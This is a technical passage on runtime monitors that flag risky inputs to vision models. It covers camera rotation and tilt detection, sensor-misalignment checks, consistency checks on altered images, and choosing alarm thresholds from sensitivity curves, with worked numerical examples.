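A monitor can also find distinctive points, such as corners, in both pictures and match them by the appearance of their surroundings. Two matched points determine both the rotation and the shift. Suppose two points lie at (0, 0) and (100, 0) in the template and at (12, 5) and (110.5, 22.4) in the new picture. The line between them now runs 98.5 pixels across and 17.4 up, so it has turned 10 degrees, and the first point shows a shift of 12 pixels across and 5 up.

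The angle of rotation can be measured more precisely from points that are farther apart. If each point's position is uncertain by half a pixel, the angle is uncertain by about 0.4 degrees for points 100 pixels apart and 0.04 degrees for points 1,000 pixels apart.

Some matches will be wrong, and some will lie on moving objects. A procedure called RANSAC handles both by picking two matches at random, calculating the rotation and shift from them, and counting how many other matches agree. After many tries, it keeps the rotation and shift that the most matches agree with. If 70% of the matches are good, both matches in a random pair will be good 49% of the time, so ten tries will almost certainly include a good pair.

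Each of these methods has scenes in which it fails:

- **Moving objects.** A lorry that fills most of the picture can produce the highest peak, or the largest group of agreeing points. The monitor then measures the lorry's movement as the camera's.
- **Repetition.** If fence posts are 40 pixels apart, shifts of 3, 43 and −37 pixels give nearly the same picture, so phase correlation finds several peaks and the points on one post match those on the next.
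- **Blur.** A camera that turns at 30 degrees a second during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second turns by 0.6 degrees. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, this smears every point over about 19 pixels.
- **Rounded shapes.** According to *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), feature points are inaccurate in natural scenes without sharp corners, and they often cluster in small parts of the picture.

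### Gravity and the horizon

Matching two pictures shows how far one has turned relative to the other, but not whether either was upright. To measure tilt, a monitor needs the direction of gravity.

An accelerometer at rest measures a camera's tilt directly. If the sensor reads 1.70 m/s² along the camera's sideways axis and 9.66 m/s² along its upright axis, the camera has rolled by the angle whose tangent is 1.70/9.66, which is 10 degrees. But the sensor responds to every acceleration, so a level vehicle braking at 2 m/s² appears tilted by 11.5 degrees. A gyroscope measures how fast the camera turns, which braking doesn't affect, but its errors accumulate. If it reads 0.01 degrees per second while standing still, the calculated angle drifts by 36 degrees in an hour. Software therefore combines the two, using the gyroscope for fast movements and the accelerometer to correct the drift.

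This combination can still be far off. *GravCal* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) recorded phone videos at all angles and calculated the direction of gravity with a common filter of this kind. The average error was 22.0 degrees and the median 13.9. On other recordings, the average was 5.1 degrees for a drone flying indoors and 29.4 degrees for racing drones, whose motors accelerate them almost constantly. The correct values for the phone videos came from the phones' own tracking software, which also uses the camera, so a moving phone can do better than this simple filter. On a fixed camera, an accelerometer is cheap and reliable.

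An inertial sensor also does not detect the rotation when software turns the picture the wrong way or somebody feeds a page into a scanner upside down.

Software can also estimate the direction of gravity from the picture itself. If the horizon is 34 pixels higher at the right edge of a 1,920-pixel-wide picture than at the left, the camera has rolled by about 1 degree. The height of the horizon gives the pitch, the angle by which the camera points up or down. Indoors, software can use the edges of walls and doors, because vertical lines in the room converge towards a single point in a tilted picture.

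Newer methods train a network to estimate, for every pixel, which way is up and how far the line of sight lies above or below the horizon. They then find the roll and pitch that best fit these estimates. *CalibAnyView* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its network with earlier methods, including *GeoCalib* (2024), on single pictures of indoor scenes. The table gives the errors in degrees.

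| Method | Roll, median | Roll, mean | Pitch, median | Pitch, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging lines (a 2023 method) | 0.86 | 9.45 | 2.43 | 10.51 |
| GeoCalib | 0.39 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 2.41 |
| CalibAnyView | 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 1.40 |

The line-based method has a much higher mean error than median error, so it usually works but sometimes fails badly. In a monitor, each of these failures could cause a false alarm.

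A method can have low errors on nearly upright pictures and still do badly when the camera has fallen over. On the phone videos, GeoCalib's average error was 2.0 degrees for tilts of up to 30 degrees but 70.6 degrees for tilts between 60 and 90. Over the whole test, its errors were almost identical to those of a program that always outputs "upright". A monitor that relied on GeoCalib would probably have missed the worst tilts.

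Zhu and Zhang trained a network on pictures taken at all angles and combined it with the inertial estimate, which lowered the average error from 22.0 to 14.2 degrees. This is accurate enough to detect a camera lying on its side, but not one that has slipped by 5 degrees. The method takes 4 milliseconds per picture on a phone.

### Has the camera slipped on its mount?

A car or robot combines data from several sensors, and its software treats the angles between them as fixed. Heat and vibration gradually change these angles, and a change of 2 degrees is enough to misplace distant objects by metres.

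*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a camera and a lidar scanner. The monitor projects the lidar's points onto the camera's picture and uses two small networks, one for each sensor, to extract features at every position. A third network then decides whether the two sets of features line up. The monitor does not estimate the angle of misalignment, which keeps it fast, at 26.5 milliseconds per check on a powerful graphics processor.

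The monitor made the correct decision 99% of the time on recordings from a standard driving dataset with simulated rotations of 0.5 to 1 degree. It missed about 2% of the misaligned cases and raised no false alarms. In training, the researchers counted rotations of up to 0.3 degrees as aligned and left out those between 0.3 and 0.5 degrees. The aligned test cases had at most 0.1 degrees of error. The monitor can therefore separate clear cases, but the test didn't measure how it behaves near its limit.

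A later experiment, *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), had less success with a method that aligns edges in the picture with edges in the lidar data. The method failed with a single frame even under mild drift. Combining several frames recovered a severe rotation, but the confidence scores were not good enough to decide safely when to apply a correction.

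When a camera and a lidar disagree, either sensor may have moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) detects whether the lidar has turned by using the apparent motion of stationary objects. While a car drives straight ahead, a lamp post should move straight backwards relative to it. If the lidar has turned sideways by 2 degrees, the post also seems to drift sideways by 3.5 centimetres for every metre driven. The method can distinguish errors in roll, pitch and yaw (a turn about the vertical axis).

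Adding a third sensor can also help identify which one has moved. *RLCNet* (2025) estimates the misalignments between a lidar, a radar and a camera for every frame. If the radar and camera are still aligned with each other but not with the lidar, the lidar has probably moved. On a vehicle with only a lidar, software can fit a plane to the road and measure the plane's tilt.

A single reading is rarely enough to justify an alarm, because mounts also vibrate. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* shows that the angles between two cameras mounted 1.2 metres apart on a car changed noticeably from frame to frame on a motorway. RLCNet therefore averages its estimates over time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor for a taxiing aircraft that raises an alarm only if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts for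 about 10 seconds.

### Networks that predict orientation

If a monitor receives single pictures from unknown cameras, such as photographs that customers upload, it can only compare each one with how such scenes usually look. A network can learn this from ordinary photographs. The software rotates each photograph by a random angle, crops away the blank corners and trains the network to predict the angle.

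Angles need special treatment because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. One solution is to give the network 360 possible answers, one per degree, and count answers close to the correct one as partly right, including across the jump from 359 to 0.

*Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) compared several such methods on photographs of everyday scenes. The best had an average error of 3.76 degrees and a median of 1.21, while the best earlier model had an average of 6.09. In one of its training runs, 97.3% of predictions were within 10 degrees of the true angle. More than half of the larger errors were close to 90 or 180 degrees, typically in close-ups or symmetrical scenes, where the network found the right axis but the wrong direction.

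Even this accuracy leads to many false alarms if rotated pictures are rare. For pictures whose true angle was close to upright, a quarter turn or a half turn, about 2% of predictions were off by more than 10 degrees. If the same rate holds for upright pictures alone, a monitor with a 10-degree limit would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 upright pictures. If only one picture in 1,000 is really rotated, nearly all of the monitor's alarms will be false.

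Woehrer also found that some networks had learned to estimate the angle from an artifact of the training procedure. JPEG compression works in blocks, which leave a faint grid in the picture. When software rotates a stored photograph, this grid rotates too. One network had an average error of 2.84 degrees on such pictures. Saving them again as JPEGs, which adds a new, upright grid, raised the error to 24.45 degrees. On strongly compressed textures with no content, the network's estimates matched the angle of the grid 96% of the time, ignoring differences of 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

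A physically tilted camera leaves no rotated grid, because it compresses the picture after the tilt. A monitor that relied on the grid would therefore pass a test on software-rotated pictures and fail in use. Re-saving every training picture after rotating it largely solved the problem, and the 3.76-degree result comes from networks trained this way. Anyone who buys or builds an orientation monitor should still test it with a physically tilted camera.

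Asking a vision-language model for the angle is a poor way to measure rotation, since even leading models have confused quarter turns. But the model's image encoder may be useful. A fixed camera's view barely changes, so an engineer could try fitting a formula like those of Gopinath and colleagues to that view, with almost no extra computation.

### Why measuring does not help with one-pixel shifts

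In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. The 0.3 degrees that Tahiraj and colleagues counted as aligned would shift this image about 10 pixels sideways. CalibAnyView's median pitch error corresponds to 22 pixels, and the indoor drone's 5-degree inertial error corresponds to more than 160.

If software shrinks the full image width to 224 pixels for the model, one input pixel covers 8.6 camera pixels, or 0.27 degrees. A one-pixel shift in the input is enough to change some answers, but 0.27 degrees is within the tolerance of the lidar check. No practical tolerance for a camera mount could rule out such small movements.

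Phase correlation is precise enough to measure one-pixel shifts, but the measurement would be of little use. The template's position is arbitrary because it depends only on where the camera was when the picture was taken, and a model may be right about one picture at that position and wrong about another. If labels change at the 2.4% rate that Shifman and Weiss measured for DINOv2, a monitor that rejected every picture displaced by one pixel would reject about 40 unchanged answers for each changed one, and some of the changed answers would have gone from wrong to right.

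Measuring displacement helps detect a camera that has slipped by several degrees or a page that was fed in sideways. To find images where a one-pixel shift changes the answer, a monitor has to compare the model's answers on shifted copies.

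## Can a monitor test the model's response instead of measuring the input?

A consistency check compares a model's answer on an input with its answers on slightly altered copies of that input. It works even if the engineer can see only the model's inputs and outputs. However, every copy needs another run of the model, and the check misses any error the model repeats on every copy. Some other monitors use the model's gradients to judge whether an unusual input matters, and others learn from images that engineers have damaged on purpose.

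### Comparing answers on altered copies

A consistency check has five steps:

1. Make copies of the input with small changes that should leave the correct answer the same or alter it predictably, such as a shift of two pixels, a turn of 3 degrees or a little added noise.
2. Run the model on the original and on each copy.
3. If the output should move with the input, undo the movement in the output.
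4. Measure how much the outputs disagree.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

The simplest measure for a classifier is the share of copies that get a different label, but this ignores changes in probability that are too small to change the label. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

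Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each category for the original and the copy. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog". If the copy gets 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.01. If it gets 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.55.

Bahat and colleagues compared a model's outputs on ImageNet photographs with its outputs on their mirror images. The difference was usually small for correct answers and large for adversarial examples. Ordinary errors were harder to separate from correct answers, so to detect them the researchers trained a small network to judge the outputs on several altered copies of an image together.

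The check worked about equally well on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without, so augmentation doesn't make it useless. Training on mirrored images rewards a network for labelling an image and its mirror image correctly, but not for giving both the same probabilities.

Some alterations to an image change a model's output even when its original answer is correct. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested classifiers on medical images of only 28 by 28 pixels and found that their average prediction over altered copies differed systematically from their prediction on the original. An engineer should therefore measure how much a model's outputs normally vary across altered copies of images it classifies correctly before setting a threshold.

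### Matching a detector's boxes

Before comparing an object detector's boxes, the software has to move them back. For a copy shifted 8 pixels to the right, it subtracts 8 from the horizontal coordinates of each box. For a mirrored image of width *W*, Sharma, Jaswal and colleagues (2026), in *Forehead ROI Localization under Real-World Imaging Degradations via Cross-View Pseudo-Labeling*, map a box with corners (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) back to

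(*W* − *x*₂, *y*₁) and (*W* − *x*₁, *y*₂).

Suppose the detector draws a box from (100, 50) to (200, 250) in an image 640 pixels wide, and a box from (445, 52) to (545, 252) in the mirrored copy. The second box maps back to (95, 52) and (195, 252) in the original image. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Here it is 0.89, above the limit of 0.75 that Sharma and colleagues used. Without the mapping, the boxes would not overlap, and the monitor would raise a false alarm.

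The same principle works for outputs with a value at every pixel. *Spatially Selective Self-Training for Unsupervised Building Change Detection* (2026) runs a network on eight rotated and mirrored copies of overhead images, then undoes each transformation on the outputs and averages them. A monitor could measure how much the eight realigned outputs differ.

When an image contains several objects, the software also has to decide which boxes belong together. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ignores overlaps of 0.5 or less and matches the remaining boxes to maximize the total overlap. It averages the overlaps of the matched boxes for each pair of copies, then averages the results over all pairs.

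In the paper's example, a detector finds two objects in copies 1 and 2 but only one in copy 3. The overlaps between copies 1 and 2 are 0.5625 and 0.6, which average 0.58. Copies 2 and 3 share one object with an overlap of 0.59. The overlap between copies 1 and 3 is only 0.47, so it counts as 0. The final score is the average of 0.58, 0.59 and 0, which is 0.39.

This score has two drawbacks as an alarm. It averages only over paired boxes, so the object missing from copy 3 doesn't lower the score for copies 2 and 3. An empty road also gets the worst possible score, 0, even if the detector correctly finds nothing. A monitor for missed pedestrians should therefore also count unpaired boxes and treat images without boxes separately.

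Manoharan and colleagues tested whether the score could identify which of two detectors did better on each image. They used nine altered copies of each image, with changes such as brightness, blur and noise, but no shifts or rotations. In their main comparison, the score identified the better detector 95% of the time, but this figure covers only the 130 of 1,000 images where both the score and the labels showed a clear difference. For three other pairs of detectors, the figure was between 73% and 91%. The detectors' average confidence did little better than chance in the main comparison. These results support using the score to compare two versions of a detector, but they don't measure how well the score catches individual errors.

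Running the detector on nine copies in turn took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, and comparing the boxes took about 4 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each, so the monitor would have to run the copies in parallel, use fewer of them, or check only about every tenth picture. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's overall performance without extra runs by comparing the overlapping candidate boxes that the detector produces before it discards duplicates.

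A consistency check may add little if the monitor already uses the model's confidence. When Sharma and colleagues selected reliable forehead boxes in 15,000 face photographs, their confidence limit rejected 1,462 candidates, including every one that the consistency tests would have rejected. Confidence is less helpful for missed objects, because a detector may produce no candidate box for them (*TRIM*, 2026). A consistency check can still reveal the miss if the detector finds the object in some of the copies.

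### Are stable answers more often right?

The visual-question-answering study by Rosenfeld and colleagues gives the clearest figures for vision-language models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 78.7% of the questions in one benchmark. Its answer stayed the same on all the altered images for 71% of the questions, and 88% of these stable answers were correct.

These percentages also show how well an alarm for unstable answers would work. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 290, of which roughly 130 would be wrong and 160 right. It would miss about 85 wrong answers. It would therefore catch about 60% of the errors, but more than half of the answers it flagged would be right. Using all 27 altered images would also require 27 extra model runs per question.

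Adding reworded and translated questions made the test stricter. Only 43% of answers were stable under all the changes, and 91% of those were correct. The stricter test rejected another 28% of the answers but only slightly improved the accuracy of those that remained.

The model's confidence already provides much of this information. It had a correlation of 0.76 with stability under image changes. If a model reports reliable probabilities, running it once may reveal much of what running it on the copies would, but not all commercial services report probabilities.

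Rosenfeld and colleagues also used small open models to predict whether a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right. They recorded which kinds of change altered the small models' answers to each question, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these records whether Gemini's answer was correct. On questions not used for training, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with a precision of 92%, meaning that 92% of the answers it accepted were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% of the correct answers at the same precision, and identifying 40% this way lowered the precision to 87%.

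This is useful for finding answers that need no further checking, but much less useful for finding errors. Gemini was right 82% of the time, so 1,000 answers would include 820 correct ones. The classifier would accept about 328 of these, along with 28 errors. It would reject the other 644, and only about 24% of those would be wrong, compared with 18% of all answers.

The method works because some questions are hard for many models, but the models' weaknesses overlap only partly. The correlation between two open models' stability ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 1 would mean exactly the same questions were stable for both. An engineer would need to retest the method for a newer commercial model, using labelled questions from the intended task.

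### Stable but wrong answers

A model can give the same wrong answer on every copy. In a simplified calculation, Manoharan and colleagues assume that a detector is right on each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that all wrong outputs are the same. Two copies then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This is 0.82 both for a detector that is right 90% of the time and for one that is right 10% of the time, so agreement indicates accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time.

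In practice, shifted or rotated copies of an image are not independent tests of the model. If sensor noise hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also hidden in a shifted copy, because the copy contains the same noise. A consistency check is best at finding errors that depend on the exact position or angle of the image, and it can't replace measuring the noise directly.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, a single shift of the image changed about 4% of Qwen3-VL-2B's correct answers and roughly 10% of its wrong ones. This suggests that a monitor that flags answers that change on one shifted copy would miss about nine in ten errors. Testing more copies would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

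Larger models can be consistently wrong too. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked models opposite questions about classic visual illusions, such as whether two shapes are the same and whether they are different. GPT-5's two answers were consistent for 92% of the pairs, but about a third of these consistent pairs were wrong. Illusions are an extreme case, because the usual answer is well known and a model may repeat it without examining the picture.

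A model can also have hidden instability, where its answer stays the same although its internal values change. *Same Answer, Different Representations* measured this by comparing the final layer's values for the original and altered images. As a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated images, the average change was 4% for shifts, 9% for rotations and 78% for words written across the image.

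For text overlays, then, an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the model processed the image the same way. Shifts and rotations caused much smaller changes, so hidden instability is a weaker objection to the checks described here. A monitor can detect some of this instability by comparing the probabilities of the model's answers, without access to internal values. If the top two answers go from 90% and 5% to 50% and 40%, the label stays the same, but the model is much closer to changing it.

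### Combining the training data with the model's gradients

An out-of-distribution monitor can raise an alarm about an unusual input that the model handles well. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to avoid this by combining two gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the input changes. One gradient is for *f*, usually the model's probability for its chosen label. The other is for log *p*, where *p* is the probability density of the training data, so it points towards more typical inputs. The score is

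∇log *p*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*) + Δ*f*(*x*).

The first term is large if making the input more typical would strongly change the model's output. The second is the sum of *f*'s second derivatives, which makes the score average zero over the training data. Since *p* is unknown, the software uses a diffusion model trained on similar data to estimate the gradient of *p*. It subtracts the average score on held-out training data to correct some of the error in this estimate, and raises an alarm if the result is far from zero.

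Kozyra and Reinert illustrate the idea with a model that predicts *x*₂ − *x*₁ from two inputs, both of which follow a standard bell curve around 0 in training. For a perfect model, the formula gives a score of *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the inputs (5, 5) score 0 and the inputs (5, −5) score 10. The first case is harmless because moving both inputs from 0 to 5 leaves the correct output at 0. A monitor that measured only how unusual the inputs were would treat both cases alike, since they are equally far from the training data.

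They then tested the method on handwritten digits. They placed each 28-by-28-pixel digit on a 64-by-64-pixel background, so that shifting the digit would not cut it off, and trained a convolutional network on these images. Shifts left both the network's accuracy and the TASTE score nearly unchanged. Larger rotations lowered accuracy and raised the score. Scores based only on how likely the images were under the training data did not distinguish between shifts and rotations.

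An engineer would want this behaviour, but the experiment is an easy case. Because the background is plain, no new content enters the picture as it would with a real camera. The results are also averages over many images rather than decisions about single ones.

TASTE was less effective at separating individual damaged CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. Its AUROC was 62%, compared with 63% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. This test is somewhat unfair to TASTE because it counts a damaged image as a case to detect even if the classifier still labels it correctly. On larger ImageNet images, TASTE took about 122 milliseconds per image, while a simple confidence score took 6. Kozyra and Reinert also note that there is no simple, practical way to test whether the model of the training data is accurate enough.

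### Training a monitor on damaged images

Engineers can also damage images in known ways, see how the model performs and train a second network to recognise the dangerous conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier that read speed signs with 98% accuracy. They applied five levels of blur and five levels of haze to 4,110 images in every combination, which gave 25 sets. They then labelled each set by the classifier's accuracy on it:

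| Classifier's accuracy | Planned response | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

The monitor, a small convolutional network, learned to predict the label from a single image. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting "drive normally".

The test was fairly easy, because the researchers split the images at random after damaging them. Most signs in the test would also have appeared in training with other amounts of blur or haze, and the test included no new kinds of damage. Each label also describes a whole set of images rather than an individual one. In a set where the classifier is 75% accurate, the correct label is "drive normally" even for the quarter of signs it misreads.

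The same procedure would work with noise or rotation. Unlike a noise meter, it can learn how several kinds of damage combine. For example, moderate blur may be harmless alone but dangerous in haze.

### Predicting how a detector performs

A detector gives each box a confidence score and reports only the boxes above a threshold. Noise or blur tends to lower these scores, so a threshold that suits clean images may hide many real objects in damaged ones. The earlier monitor by Becker and colleagues uses a detector's internal values to measure how far an image is from clean ones. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) introduces DOBI, a method that predicts how the detector will perform at every threshold.

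The study used YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector, to find people. Before deployment, the researchers applied 17 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to labelled images, each at three strengths. They ran the unchanged detector on each version and recorded three measures at each confidence threshold: its precision (the share of its boxes that contain people), its recall (the share of people it finds) and its false alarms. They then trained a small network to predict how these measures vary with the threshold, using the detector's internal values for a single image.

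On new images with the same kinds of damage, the predicted precision-recall curves had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average curve. The researchers also used the predictions to choose a threshold for each image, and measured the result by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| How the threshold was chosen | F1 score |
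|---|---|
| Best for clean images | 0.6407 |
| Best for the average of all conditions | 0.6536 |
| DOBI's prediction for each image | 0.6604 |
| Best for each condition, using the test labels | 0.6620 |

DOBI came close to the best possible result, but a better fixed threshold would have achieved about two-thirds of its gain over the clean-image threshold. Compared with the clean-image threshold, DOBI raised recall from 51% to 57% but also raised false alarms from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a person than to raise a false alarm.

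A simpler monitor that identified the kind of damage and looked up a stored curve did about as well on F1 and predicted the curves more accurately. For new combinations of damage, a more detailed version of DOBI had a lower average error than the lookup, mainly because it made fewer large errors.

DOBI predicts how well the detector performs under a condition such as heavy noise, not whether it missed a person in a particular image. One predicted threshold per condition worked as well as a separate one for each image. The experiments did not include shifts or rotations. For conditions unlike those in training, the predictions can be worse than the average curve.

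### What these monitors need

A noise meter needs only the image and a threshold from the model's sensitivity curve. The other monitors need more preparation or more access to the model, and some need more work when the model changes.

| Monitor | What it needs | Extra work for each image | What to redo when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise meter | The image | A filter or similar calculation | Sensitivity curve and threshold |
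| Consistency check | Suitable changes, and a way to undo them in the output | One model run per copy | Normal disagreement and threshold |
| TASTE | The model's gradients, and a second model of the training data | Gradient calculations and a run of the second model | Average score and threshold |
| Monitor trained on damaged images | Labelled images with the expected kinds of damage | A run of a small network | Accuracy on each set, labels and monitor |
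| DOBI | The same, plus the detector's internal values | A run of a small network | Performance curves and monitor |

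## Where should the alarm threshold lie, and what should follow an alarm?

An alarm threshold should lie where the model's error rate becomes unacceptable, but engineers often find that point hard to define. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems such as driver assistance. Five of them had trouble defining the metrics that a monitor needs.

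### From a sensitivity curve to a threshold

To draw a sensitivity curve for noise, an engineer adds increasing amounts of noise to labelled test images and plots the model's share of wrong answers at each level. The table gives invented figures for a factory camera whose model sorts good parts from faulty ones. The engineer tests the same 2,000 images at every noise level, measured on the 0-to-255 scale.

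| Noise level σ | Wrong answers | Error rate | Error rate with an allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 42 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 48 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 15 | 60 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 80 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 120 | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 200 | 10.0% | 11.1% |

The last column allows for luck in the choice of test images. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* images, it gives

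*p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In about 95% of such tests, the true error rate lies below this value.

The engineer then has to set a tolerable error rate. In a factory, this can be based on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs €4 on average, and having a person inspect the part instead costs €0.20. Inspection is worthwhile when more than 5% of answers are wrong, because 5% of €4 is €0.20. If a wrong answer could injure somebody, cost is a poor basis for the decision. The functional-safety report from the Bureau of Indian Standards derives acceptable failure rates from the target for the whole system.

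The measured error rate reaches 5% at a σ of 22.5, halfway between 20 and 25. The more cautious figures in the last column reach 5% at about 20.7. If the noise estimator can read 10% too low, an image with a σ of 20.7 may give a reading of only 18.6, so the monitor should raise the alarm at 18.6.

The engineer can avoid guessing this margin by running the monitor's own estimator on every test image and plotting the model's errors against its readings instead of the added noise. The curve then includes the estimator's mistakes and any noise already in the test images. This works only if the test images have the same textures as the images in use.

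An overall curve can hide a serious weakness. If cracked parts make up 5% of the test images and their error rate rises from 2% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only 1.4 percentage points. The engineer should therefore plot a separate curve for each kind of fault that matters.

Rotation curves need to be measured at closely spaced angles, because errors can peak between two angles that the model handles well. Some models also do better on upside-down pictures than on sideways ones, so a monitor may need a list of permitted angle ranges instead of one limit.

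### Limits taken from the training data

A simpler method sets the limit at the highest noise level in the training images. It needs no labelled tests, but it doesn't take the model's accuracy into account. Suppose the factory's training images had a σ of at most 8. The monitor would reject images with a σ of 10, although the model gets 97.6% of them right. If the developers had added noise with a σ of up to 30 during training, the limit would be 30, where the model in the table is wrong 10% of the time. A single unusually noisy training image can also raise the limit.

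Ignoring the most extreme training images keeps a freak image from distorting the threshold, but it fixes how often the monitor raises an alarm, regardless of how often the model is wrong. In one experiment, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) used a threshold that discarded 30% of the training data, to be cautious. A monitor set this way will reject roughly 30% of ordinary images whether the model is wrong on 20% of them or on 1%.

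Separate limits on each measurement also miss gaps in the training data that lie inside the permitted ranges. The Bureau of Indian Standards considers simple boundaries on the input unlikely to detect such gaps, particularly when the input has many dimensions. For example, the training images may be clean in bright light and noisy in dim light. A noisy image in bright light is then within the permitted ranges for both noise and brightness, but the model has never trained on that combination.

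The training range is still a sensible limit for a new system until somebody has measured its sensitivity curve. Even afterwards, the threshold should never exceed the highest level the engineer tested.

### Noise and rotation together

Separate limits can mislead even when the engineer takes both from sensitivity curves. This table extends the invented factory example to parts that lie at an angle.

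| Noise level σ | Upright | Turned by 5° | Turned by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 14.0% |

A noise level of 20 is tolerable for an upright part, and a rotation of 10 degrees is tolerable without noise. Together they give an error rate of 14%, nearly three times the limit. If the two effects had added up, the rate would have been 6.5%, which is still above the limit.

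The monitor should therefore lower its noise limit as the angle grows. Before any margins are applied, the 5% line lies at a σ of 22.5 for upright parts, 15.7 for parts turned by 5 degrees and 1.7 for parts turned by 10 degrees. The software can store these values in a table and interpolate between them.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Seven noise levels, seven angles, five degrees of blur and five of brightness make 1,225 combinations, or 2.45 million model runs if each combination is tested on 2,000 images. It makes sense to start with changes that share a cause. Dim light, for example, increases shot noise and requires a longer exposure, which blurs moving parts.

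### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Three numbers describe the effect of a threshold once the monitor is running:

safety gain = errors caught / all inputs

residual hazard = errors missed / all inputs

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / all inputs

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. The safety gain divided by the error rate is the monitor's recall, the share of errors it catches. The availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the monitor's false-alarm rate.

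Suppose 1,000 parts pass the factory camera. In 900 of the images the noise is below the threshold, and the model gets 18 of these wrong. The other 100 trigger the alarm, and the model would have got 8 of them wrong and 92 right. The safety gain is 0.8%, the residual hazard 1.8% and the availability cost 9.2%.

This monitor catches only 8 of 26 errors, even though it measures the noise perfectly, because most errors occur on ordinary images. It still saves money, because inspecting 100 parts costs €20 and prevents errors that would have cost €32. A lower threshold would catch a few more errors, but the extra inspections would cost more than they save, since only 3% to 4% of answers are wrong at noise levels between 15 and 18.6.

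These formulas treat all errors alike, which is wrong for many systems. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is worse than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. Their general definitions therefore use two scores, one for safety and one for progress with the task, each summed over everything that follows the model's output. The safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it. The residual hazard is the average safety score with a perfect model minus the average with the monitor. The availability cost is the average task score without the monitor minus the average with it. These definitions reduce to the simple formulas when a missed error scores 0 for safety, a rejected correct output scores 0 for the task, and everything else scores 1.

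The choice of metric can change whether a monitor seems worth using. In a driving simulation by the same researchers, the availability cost was 6.5% when they counted wrongly rejected frames, but 80% when they counted the time the car spent moving, because the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues examined a drone that looks for an emergency landing site and, if it finds none, stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. If the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone may come down on a road, so the safety gain for that image is negative.

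### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. At 30 frames a second it gives 18 false alarms a minute.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms close together, for example three in five consecutive frames. If each frame has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least three in five is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 1%, this is about 1 in 100,000, or roughly one false alarm an hour.

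Consecutive frames are far from independent, however. If a patch of gravel causes an error in the noise estimate, the error will last for as long as the gravel is in view. The 18 false alarms in a minute may then all come from one stretch of 18 frames, lasting 0.6 seconds. The three-in-five rule would turn them into one alarm a minute, which is 60 times as many as the calculation predicts. The only reliable way to find the real rate is to run the monitor on hours of recorded video from the intended camera and count the alarms.

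The three-in-five rule also delays alarms for real faults and can miss some. A monitor that detects a fault in 80% of the affected frames meets the rule 94% of the time, again assuming independence, but one that detects it in only 30% of them meets the rule 16% of the time. The delay is at least two frames, or 67 milliseconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 1.3 metres.

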